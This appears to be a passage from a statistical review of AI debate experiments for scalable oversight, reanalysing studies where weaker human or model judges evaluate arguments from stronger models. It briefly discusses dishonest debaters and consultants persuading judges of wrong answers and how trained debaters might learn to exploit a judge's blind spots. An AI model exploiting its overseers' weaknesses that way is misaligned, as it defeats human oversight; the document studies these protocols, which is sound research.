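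Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The difference of −2 points has an interval of −15 to 10, so this is a weak null result. Michael and colleagues compared it with their result for human debaters and concluded that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as the debaters become more skilled. But debate's advantage over consultancy was only about 13 points larger with human debaters than with GPT-4, with an interval of −4 to 29, so the data do not establish that skill changes this advantage.

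Khan and colleagues also used AI debaters, but their model was stronger and chose each speech from 16 attempts. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with each other and for the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key. In the test phase, each judge received 47 questions, and together they gave 953 verdicts. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with assigned consultancy and 60% with no help.

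Two of the four protocols were static, meaning the judge read a finished transcript, and the other two let the judge take part. Debate beat consultancy in both forms, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.048. If the four protocols had equal shares of the verdicts, the interval for a ten-point gain would be about ±7 points.

Both p-values pass a Holm correction for two tests. But if the tests treat verdicts as independent, a design effect of 1.02 would raise the p-value of 0.048 above 0.05. The static result would remain significant up to a design effect of about 2.8.

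### Why the results differ

All four experiments drew their questions from QuALITY, but they differed in almost everything else:

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Human debaters, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of debate | One speech per side | Two speeches per side | 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Five minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
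| Baseline | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Assigned consultancy | Assigned consultancy |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 chosen from 32 | 19 people who also debated | 21 chosen from 30 |
| Lift in points | −1.6 to −4.6 | −3 and 0 | +10 | +10 |

Debate length alone is an unlikely explanation. In the 2022 two-turn experiment, a second round of arguments brought no benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 experiment with language-model judges, found equal accuracy after one-turn and two-turn debates. However, six of the 24 wrong debate verdicts in Michael and colleagues' experiment came from judges who had stopped after one round. Selecting good judges was not sufficient either, since the 2022 experiment did so and still found no benefit.

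Different baselines probably explain part of the difference. The 2022 experiments had no consultancy, and the later ones had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Arguments could add nothing to a fair set of quotations even if two opposed advocates are better than one who is wrong half the time. The amount of evidence doesn't explain debate's advantage in the later experiments. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a human consultant quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did together, and judges still did worse with the consultant. Debate may help because both sides choose the quotations.

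But the baseline can't be the whole explanation. Khan and colleagues also tested judges with no help, and debate beat that baseline by 28 points. In the closest comparison from the single-turn experiment, the full package beat the story alone by 1 to 5 points, but those judges had only 90 seconds to use everything they were given. In the two-turn experiment, judges had time to search the story and reached 81% to 83% accuracy without any arguments. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy on similar questions is about 92.5%, so debate could add little.

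These explanations fit the data, but four experiments that changed several things at once can't separate them. An experimenter could cross two of the factors by giving only some judges access to the story and comparing debate with the same baseline in both groups. Assuming 80% accuracy, detecting a ten-point difference between the groups in debate's gain over the baseline would take about 500 independent verdicts in each of the four cells, or about 2,000 in total. That is twice as many as Khan and colleagues collected in their test phase.

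Researchers at New York University replaced the hidden story with a different handicap by asking people who could not program to judge debates about the output of short programs. They dropped the project in that form after two pilots, each with five judges, four questions, ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions the AI systems argued too poorly for wrong answers, and on hard ones they made too many mistakes on both sides. Judges did well even with consultancy, so the setting did not reproduce the danger the researchers wanted to study, which was a persuasive expert misleading a layperson. The pilots were also far too small to rank the protocols. With ten verdicts per protocol and 80% accuracy, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would be about ±35 points even if the questions were unrelated.

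### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the hidden-story experiments started with almost no view about the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied people who might already believe something false. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant chose the statement that seemed correct, either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again.

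The human study had 507 participants in five conditions, though the group sizes that the appendix gives or implies add up to 493. Each person judged one debate or consultancy, so the unit of analysis is the person. The researchers recruited about 690 people, excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some at random to balance prior beliefs. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so the exclusions could have affected the protocols differently.

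Under debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with a p-value of 0.028 after Holm correction. Under consultancy, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, with a corrected p-value of 1.0. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But a significant change under debate and a nonsignificant one under consultancy do not establish that the two protocols' effects differ. The interval for the change under consultancy is −17 to 12 points, so consultancy could have improved accuracy substantially.

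Before the experiment, the researchers calculated that 200 participants would give 80% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between the five conditions and two kinds of prior belief. That calculation does not cover the comparison of final accuracy between debate and consultancy. With 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, the minimum detectable effect for that comparison is about 21 points.

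Carro and colleagues say they used Fisher's exact test to compare protocols, but for individual human judges they give a result only for two versions of debate. Their appendix has enough detail to make the missing comparison, and the calculations that follow are not theirs. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 34 of 38 | 23 of 41 |
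| Wrong before, right after | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right after, in total | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |

The difficulty is that the debate group started ten points lower, before anyone had read an argument. The gap is within the range of chance (p = 0.19), but it affects every way of comparing the groups:

| Debate minus consultancy | Difference in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 | −6 to 24 | 0.25 |
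| Change in accuracy | 18.8 | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted to the same start | 12.2 | −1 to 26 | 0.08 |

Comparing final accuracy does not account for the debate group's lower initial accuracy. Comparing changes in accuracy overcorrects for it, because a group with more wrong answers has more to correct. Scores that are low by chance also tend to rise when people answer again. The adjusted row assumes that 46% of judges in each group start with the right answer, the average of the two groups, and applies each protocol's own rates of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of these p-values is corrected for multiple comparisons.

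The counts also complicate the paper's title. Among judges who started out wrong, 35% ended up right after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Debate's advantage came from the judges who started out right. Only 4 of 38 abandoned the correct answer after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. That difference has a p-value of about 0.001, but it was found by looking through the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. One would expect such a difference with assigned consultancy if judges tend to go along with the consultant.

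Another 232 participants read debates and gave a verdict before discussing them in groups. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one condition and 3.8 in the other. Across all 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points (interval 5 to 16). This is probably a better estimate than the headline gain of 16. This larger group's initial accuracy was also much closer to the consultancy group's, and its final accuracy was 9.9 points higher (interval −2 to 22). Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 80 people in the consultancy group.

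Two further claims by Carro and colleagues need care. In one condition, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which was not significantly above chance. The researchers infer that the benefit carries over because the result was close to that of ordinary debate, but the interval for the difference between the two conditions is −15 to 13 points. They also report that the accuracy of majority votes by groups of three rose from 43% to 62.5%. These groups never met. The researchers formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the result comes from reanalysing the same verdicts and doesn't independently confirm the benefit.

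The closest earlier study is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which also divided judges by whether their prior beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. According to Carro and colleagues, it used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to hold firmer views. Its human judges started from higher accuracy and gained less. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate so that one debate could not influence the judgment of the next, which they present as a difference from the earlier design. Their design requires another participant for every additional verdict. Having each person judge several debates requires fewer participants and allows each person to serve under both protocols, but the analysis must then treat the person as a cluster.

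### Deference and repeated judgments

Deference to an AI system that is usually right can look like good judgment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for such deference in transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, where people with a model's help had outperformed both the model alone and unassisted people.

On questions of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody caught the model's errors. Harder questions could also explain the pattern, since they would lead to both longer conversations and more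 mistakes. The five reported p-values range from 0.013 to 0.106, and none would remain significant after a Holm correction for five tests. They were also calculated as if the 399 conversations were independent. But Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset with a stronger model, which is better evidence than any of the p-values.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each while consulting GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who didn't read the debate scored 69%, significantly below the model, and people who did scored 73%, which was not significantly below it. The 4-point difference between the two groups has a confidence interval of about −2 to 10, even before allowing for repeated answers by the same person, so the result doesn't show that the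 debate helped.

In the second experiment, 106 people each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and could check it online. Half also received research guidance from the same model. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage from the guidance. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

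This design could have produced 5,088 verdicts, but the researchers planned to compare the average number of correct answers per person, which makes the person the unit of analysis. Their advance simulation gave 90% power to detect a gain of four correct answers out of 48, or 8.3 percentage points, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the verdicts were independent and 75% were right, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The design effect is therefore about 4.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between two verdicts by the same person. With that correlation, doubling the number of questions per person would reduce the standard error only to 2.4 points, while doubling the number of people would reduce it to 1.8.

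The same correlation between a judge's verdicts would matter in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where 19 people gave all the verdicts. With about eight debates and five consultancies per judge, the confidence interval for debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy would widen to about −2 to 23 points, and the p-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.09. This correction overstates the uncertainty to the extent that the same people judged both protocols, because differences in their skill would then partly cancel out.

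## Language-model judges, from hidden texts to other tasks

Unlike a person, a language model can judge thousands of debates without carrying anything over from one to the next, so experimenters can give it the same questions under every protocol. Two papers from 2024 established this approach. Khan and colleagues ran their hidden-story experiment with both model and human judges, and Kenton and colleagues then extended the design to eight more tasks. As of late 2026, the models in both papers are several generations old, and later experiments have revised some of the findings.

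As in the previous section, intervals and minimum detectable effects without a named source come from the published figures and assume independent questions.

### Hidden stories with a model as the judge

In the main comparison, copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued, and each speech was selected as the most persuasive of 16 attempts. The judge was a model of similar ability that could not read the story. It picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after an assigned consultancy and 48% with no help, compared with 92.5% when it was allowed to read the story. The score with no help is no better than chance, which suggests that the judge had not learned the answers in training.

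These figures come from only 47 questions, the same ones the human judges answered. Each question is about a different story, so clustering by story is not a problem. If debate and consultancy had been tested on separate sets of questions, debate's 22-point lead would have an interval of 3 to 41 points. The actual interval is probably narrower, because both protocols used the same questions and each consultancy score averages two runs, one for each answer.

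Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and debate beat both baselines with every judge model they tried. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the unaided judge and the judge who could read the story, compared with 62% on the 47 questions. With 400 questions, the interval for a lift is about ±6 points, or ±8 if up to five questions share a story and their results correlate at 0.1. A lift of around 20 points would be well above zero even with the wider interval. However, all the judges read the same transcripts, so their agreement is evidence that the lift does not depend on one judge, but not that new debates would produce similar results.

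In the human experiments of 2022, arguments added nothing to a fair set of quotations. Khan and colleagues ran a related test with a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which did much better with only the debaters' quotations than with quotations and arguments together. It did worse with arguments alone. Much of debate's benefit in this setting may therefore come from having two opposed parties choose the evidence, while the arguing itself may help the side that is wrong.

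Khan and colleagues also settled on the hidden-story setting after debate had done poorly in other settings. An appendix describes earlier trials in which GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten public benchmarks, with nothing hidden. Debate did worse than a single model on nine of them, though the baseline was the best of several prompting methods on each benchmark, which slightly favours it. Using GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not help either. The researchers recommended hidden texts partly because models there can make a plausible case for the wrong answer. In other settings, debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded. A concession raises the judge's accuracy without the judge having to weigh the arguments, so the researchers tuned their prompts to win debates rather than to raise accuracy.

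### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the judge lacks ability and not just information. They based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues where they could, and sampled 128 two-answer questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hide a text from the judge: the science-fiction stories, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation. Five "closed" tasks, which hide nothing, cover general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and GPQA without the explanation. The last task combines college-level questions with images.

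Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing in the main experiment. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, then GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro at about the same level, and then Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could process images.

| Kind of task | Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Debate compared with direct question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (3 tasks) | Better | Better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
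| Closed (5 tasks) | Better | Worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1) |
| Images (1 task) | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the hidden-text tasks, direct question answering means answering without the text. Every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the text.

Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy is the best-supported result, though the baseline is weak for the reasons given earlier. Debate did better on all nine tasks. Two of those tasks use the same science questions, but counting them as one still leaves eight wins out of eight, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the protocols were equally good. The result is least certain on the image task, where consultancy is significantly worse according to the main text, but an appendix lists the task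 as the exception to the low p-values.

The closed tasks are closer to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, and there the evidence for debate over direct question answering is weak. Kenton and colleagues set aside Gemma 7B as probably too weak a judge to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was no weaker than the debaters. Both had done worse with debate. Of the other two judges, GPT-3.5 improved significantly (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The GPT-3.5 result is not significant after a Holm correction for all four judges, or even for only the two that the researchers considered informative. With 640 closed questions, its p-value corresponds to a gain of roughly 4 points. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate had a small benefit or none.

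They also read 24 closed-task debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In the hidden-story experiment, by contrast, human judges who went wrong after a debate had usually done so because the honest debater chose poor quotations. Better debaters could fix the problem of poor quotations but may do little about the judge's logical errors.

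### When the models choose their side

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the arguing model chooses its answer. They reused existing runs for both open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, they labelled as the protagonist the debater defending the answer the model gave when asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

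Under these conditions, debate lost its lead in accuracy. On hidden-text tasks, judges did better with open consultancy than with open debate. On closed and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, while weaker judges did worse with debate on closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't print them, so the exact differences are not published.

They argue for debate on other grounds. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Training on the verdicts would reward every wrong answer the judge accepts, so rejecting wrong answers may matter more than their frequency suggests.

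The two views can be reconciled with some arithmetic. If the model picks the right answer with probability *p*, debate breaks even on accuracy when

gain on wrong choices = *p*/(1 − *p*) × loss on right choices.

For each point of accuracy debate loses when the model is right, it has to gain 7.3 points when the model is wrong to break even on hidden-text tasks, 5.3 on closed tasks and 2.4 on the image task. The more reliable the model is, the harder it is for debate to raise overall accuracy. A developer who thinks accepting a wrong answer is several times as bad as rejecting a right one could reasonably prefer debate even if it lowers overall accuracy.

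The evidence that debate catches wrong answers comes from the small share of questions on which the model chose wrongly, about 46 with hidden texts, 102 closed and 37 with images. For a judge that is right about half the time on these questions, the intervals around its accuracy are roughly ±14, ±10 and ±16 points. Kenton and colleagues describe debate's advantage as large, and it appears with several judges, but those judges all faced the same small sets of questions.

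### What the error bars pool

Kenton and colleagues explain in an appendix on error bars how they calculated their 95% intervals. In most experiments, they gave the judge each question twice, with the answers in opposite orders. They averaged the two results before calculating the intervals, so that each question counted once. Counting the two verdicts separately could have made the intervals up to 30% too narrow.

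They then treated all the averaged scores for a given judge, protocol and kind of task as independent draws from one population. This does little harm for questions about the same story, because at most five questions share a story in the set of 400 from which they drew their 128. If the correlation within a story is 0.1, the design effect is at most about 1.13.

Pooling the tasks matters more. The interval for closed tasks treats 640 questions on logic, mathematics, science and other subjects as draws from a single pool. This makes it slightly too wide if the claim concerns only these five tasks, because differences in difficulty between tasks add to the variance. If the claim concerns closed tasks in general, each task is one observation. Suppose the true lift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. Five closed tasks then give an interval of about ±6 points, and three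 hidden-text tasks give about ±12, however many questions each task contains. Counting only questions gives about ±4 and ±5.

The intervals also describe each protocol's accuracy, not the lift. To compare protocols, Kenton and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which works like Du's sign-flip test but with questions in place of training seeds. The test uses the pairing correctly but gives a p-value without an interval.

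The main experiment contains 111 combinations of task, judge and protocol. Grouping the tasks by kind gives 39 pairwise comparisons between protocols, not counting the versions in which models choose their side. Kenton and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. If no protocol were better than any other, about two of the 39 tests would be significant by chance. The main results for consultancy have low p-values and would probably remain significant after a correction, but the one result favouring debate over direct question answering on closed tasks does not.

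The paper's experiments could also have missed real effects among the many changes that made no significant difference, such as cutting three rounds of debate to one. With the variance from the earlier worked example, the minimum detectable effect is about 5.5 points on closed tasks, 7 on hidden-text tasks and 12 on the image task. The experiments would usually have missed a 3-point effect, so these results do not show that the number of rounds is unimportant.

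### Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues took their title from a different claim, that judges get more accurate as debaters get more persuasive. If this is true, debate would work better as AI systems improve, as a protocol for overseeing very capable systems needs to.

They measured persuasiveness without using the answer key. They made 20 debaters from four models by varying how many attempts the model made at each speech and whether it revised them after criticism. In a tournament of 40 matches on 291 questions, pairs of debaters argued both sides of every question, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the winners. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A debater rated *D* points above its opponent should win a share

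1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of debates, so a lead of 200 points means winning 76% of the time. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions and recorded how often the judge was right. Debaters with higher ratings produced more accurate verdicts.

They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the right and the wrong answer, and the gap between the two grew with overall persuasiveness. This second result usefully repeats the first on new questions, but it is not another line of evidence, because the rating formula converts the gap directly into accuracy. When a debater faces its own copy, the judge is right exactly when the copy with the right answer wins, so a gap of 200 points predicts 76% accuracy.

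The experiment has plenty of questions but few models. Seven of the 20 debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3, and Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. A correlation of 0.44 between rating and accuracy would be significant with 20 unrelated debaters, but it would have to reach 0.95 if there were only four.

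Varying the number of attempts within one model avoids this problem, because nothing else about the debater changes. For GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, choosing from more attempts raised both persuasiveness and accuracy. But GPT-4-Turbo both judged the debates and selected the best attempts. When a different model selected them, accuracy was lower and its link with persuasiveness was weaker. The trend did hold when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates.

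Persuasiveness may also partly reflect skill at quoting. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and invented fewer of them. Since quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations with arguments, better reading and quoting could explain much of the trend. If so, the trend would carry over poorly to tasks with nothing to quote.

Kenton and colleagues found results that fit this explanation. They rated five debaters, again built from only four models, using 512 one-round debates. Stronger debaters led to higher accuracy on hidden-text tasks, but on closed tasks the debaters differed less in both rating and accuracy. Choosing the best of four attempts raised the debater's rating without significantly raising accuracy, although four attempts is a weaker test than 16. The intervals around the ratings come from resampling debates, so they leave out the uncertainty from having so few debaters.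 The judges may also have distorted the ratings. The judges and three of the four models were Google's, and GPT-3.5 scored lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judges favoured their own family of models.

Khan and colleagues reported the opposite trend for consultancy, in which more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Part of this trend follows from the definitions. Let *c* be how often the judge believes a consultant with the right answer and *i* how often the judge believes one with the wrong answer. The consultant's win rate is (*c* + *i*)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *i*)/2, so any rise in *i* raises the win rate and lowers accuracy by the same amount. The researchers also fitted the trend line with an artificial point at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%, which is true by definition but pulls the line downwards.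 The informative finding is that extra attempts helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

It is uncertain whether any of these rankings apply to human judges. People were about equally accurate when judging two of the weaker debaters, which model judges had rated 139 points apart. In 2026, after more than 40 experiments with model judges, Carro and colleagues concluded that the benefit they had found for people did not extend to weaker models.

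### The objection that the debaters were never trained

Kenton and colleagues caution that all their results come from models that were prompted, not trained, to debate. The theory of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, concerns debaters at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. The hope is that both debaters then do best by telling the truth, because an opponent can always expose a lie. Debaters would reach equilibrium only after training on the judge's verdicts until they stopped improving. A prompted model has had no such training and may miss the decisive rebuttal. On this view, a null result from an inference-only experiment does not refute the theory.

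The argument is sound, but it also weakens positive results. If the closed-task results should be dismissed because the debaters weren't trained to debate, so should the 22-point lift on hidden stories. Developers had trained the models in both experiments to be honest, which probably made them poor advocates for wrong answers. A debater trained only to win might learn to argue for falsehoods much better, or learn which errors a particular judge overlooks.

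In practice, researchers have treated inference-only results as relevant. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes a plan to show success with prompted models before attempting training. Kenton and colleagues regard picking the best of several attempts as a rough substitute for training. Neither this nor adding extra rounds raised accuracy, and they called both results mildly negative signs for debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post on code and logic problems, is more cautious. Removing the rebuttals left the judge's scores essentially unchanged, but the post does not treat this as evidence that rebuttals would be useless in training.

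Kenton and colleagues also defend debate on the grounds that the comparison may favour direct question answering, because developers fine-tune models to answer questions directly and probably give them little practice in judging debates. Training judges on debates would test this and take far fewer resources than training debaters.

If someone plans to use debate with prompted models, for example to check answers after training, an inference-only experiment still tests exactly the procedure they would use. For debate as a training method, it measures the signal from which training would start. This matters because a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at the start would reward the debaters for something other than truth. Elasky and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of this "narrower prerequisite", namely whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal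 than the alternatives on tasks with checkable answers.

Reading the transcripts can also show where a debate failed. If the honest debater never mentions the flaw, training might teach it to. If the debater points out the flaw and the judge ignores it, as often happened in the logic debates, training would help only if the debater learned to give an explanation that this judge can follow, and it might instead teach the dishonest debater to exploit the judge's weakness. An accuracy score alone does not distinguish these cases, so a null result is more informative when the experimenters have also read the transcripts.

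## How results change with the judge's prompt and the model pairing

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate raised a weaker judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on three model pairings and made almost no difference on two others. They then gave the stored debates from one of the first three pairings to a stronger judge with a simpler prompt, and the gain fell from 14 points to 2.

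As in the previous sections, calculations without a named source use the published figures and assume independent questions.

### Five pairings

The judge in this experiment sees the whole problem and accepts or rejects a proposer's solution. The critic, a second copy of the proposer's model, first says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The proposer and critic then argue for two rounds, writing simultaneously. The critic is told that it loses if it disputes a solution the judge finds correct, so it has a reason not to object to everything. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution for two rounds with no critic.

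Three pairings worked on 976 programming-contest problems. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer / judge) | Lift of debate over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
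| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 per hundred verdicts, while wrongful rejections fell by less than 2. The extra text in a debate does not seem to explain the improvement. Adding a second independent consultant raised macro-F1 by only 2.1 points (interval −1.5 to 5.6) on the larger Qwen pairing and lowered it by 5.6 points on the smaller one.

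The intervals in the table account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. For a claim about stronger and weaker models in general, each pairing counts as one observation. The five lifts average 9.0 points with a standard deviation of 7.7, so the interval for the average is −0.6 to 18.5. Even this interval is too narrow because the pairings aren't independent, since Qwen3.5-35B is the judge in one and the proposer and critic in another. The task may matter too, as debate helped in both puzzle pairings but in only one of the three code pairings.

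### One pairing with two prompts and two judges

The original prompt for code problems told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace an example through the code itself. It also told the judge to reject a solution only if it found a specific input on which the code failed, and to lean towards accepting when in doubt. The researchers read transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing and found that the judge sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. In one case it rejected correct code for a list-indexing error that the line above prevented. They wrote a simpler prompt without these instructions and reran the judging step on the stored transcripts. They also tried both prompts with a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the proposer and critic.

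| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

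The consultancy score rises by almost 13 points from the top row to the bottom, while the debate score changes by no more than 1.4. Most of the original gain from debate therefore came from the judge's poor performance without a critic, which was partly due to its prompt.

At least half of the simpler prompt's improvement in macro-F1 must have come from the judge catching more wrong solutions. Under the original prompt, the judge rejected a correct solution in only 3.5% of consultancies and accepted a wrong one in 16%. Removing every wrongful rejection would have raised macro-F1 from 69 to about 73, but the simpler prompt raised it to 77. These published error counts don't fit well with the explanation in the post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where Elasky and colleagues describe a large rise in false negatives and think the original prompt led the judge to overrule correct solutions.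 Two of the instructions deleted from that prompt could explain why the judge then caught more wrong solutions, because demanding a failing input and leaning towards acceptance both make it harder to reject a solution.

The researchers treat 7.3 points as the prompt-robust estimate for this pairing. It is a better estimate than 14.0, but it comes from one alternative prompt, which they wrote after reading transcripts from the same problems. A third prompt could give an even lower figure.

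The fall in lift from 14.0 to 7.3 points is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.4 points if the errors in the two lifts are independent or positively correlated. The fall from 3.3 to 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. So although debate's lift with the stronger judge is significant under one prompt and not under the other, this is not evidence that the prompt mattered for that judge.

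The two prompts also give a rough first estimate of how much lift varies with the judge's prompt, which most experiments don't measure. Lifts of 14.0 and 7.3 points have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, whereas the standard error from the choice of questions is only 1.9. The estimate is very imprecise because it comes from two values, and the prompts were not drawn at random. If the puzzle lifts vary as much with the prompt, the interval for the Opus pairing widens from 6–26 to about 2–29.

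On the gpt-oss pairing, the simpler prompt had the opposite effect and lowered scores under every protocol, by 2.4 points for consultancy and by 5.5 to 6.9 for the others. Part of this drop may be due to formatting rather than worse judgment. The judge has to give its verdict in a machine-readable format, and the share of readable debate verdicts fell from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the deleted instructions had helped this model follow the format. Scoring both prompts only on questions where both produced readable verdicts would show how much of the drop was due to formatting. Debate's lift over consultancy changed from 1.4 points to −1.6, and neither figure is significant.

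The researchers tried a second prompt on two pairings, and the division into successes and failures stayed the same. The other three lifts were each measured with a single prompt. The researchers also tried a stronger judge on the smaller Qwen pairing, but withheld the scores because that judge often got stuck repeating itself.

### About thirty comparisons and two null results

Elasky and colleagues count about 30 paired comparisons in their paper and group them into families, such as the five main lifts. They report that the headline results remain significant after a Holm correction within each family, but they did not correct across families. Applying Holm to all the published p-values at once leaves the lifts for the larger Qwen pairing and the Gemini pairing significant. The Opus lift (p = 0.003) is almost exactly at its threshold, and the 3.3-point lift with the stronger judge (p =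 0.008) is no longer significant.

For the two null results, the researchers calculate minimum detectable effects of 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 for the smaller Qwen pairing, and conclude that debate gave no lift larger than about 3 to 5 points. The confidence intervals are more direct evidence, and they exclude lifts above 3.7 points for gpt-oss and above 3.1 for the smaller Qwen pairing. The Qwen pairing has the larger minimum detectable effect but the lower upper bound because a minimum detectable effect doesn't depend on the lift the experiment measured. Neither interval lies entirely within 2 points of zero, so if 2 points is the largest difference a developer would ignore, these results do not establish that debate and consultancy are equally good.

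The researchers' labels "responders" and "non-responders" also make the boundary between pairings look sharper than it is. With the stronger judge, the larger Qwen pairing still has a significant lift of 3.3 points, and gpt-oss has a nonsignificant one of 1.4. Those lifts differ by 1.9 points with a standard error of about 1.7, so the difference isn't statistically significant. The original lifts of 14.0 and 1.4 points clearly differ.

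### Does debate help when the critic is better than the judge?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helped on three pairings because the critic offered a "usable advantage". For this, the critic has to tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The first condition separates the three successes from the two failures perfectly, but with only five pairings this could easily happen by chance. There are ten ways to choose three pairings from five, so a measure unrelated to the lift would rank the three successes highest one time in ten. The researchers also considered the judge's raw ability and the generator–verifier gap, which is how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them. Neither separated the successes from the failures. With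 three independent measures, all unrelated to the lift, the chance that at least one would rank the three successes highest is 27%.

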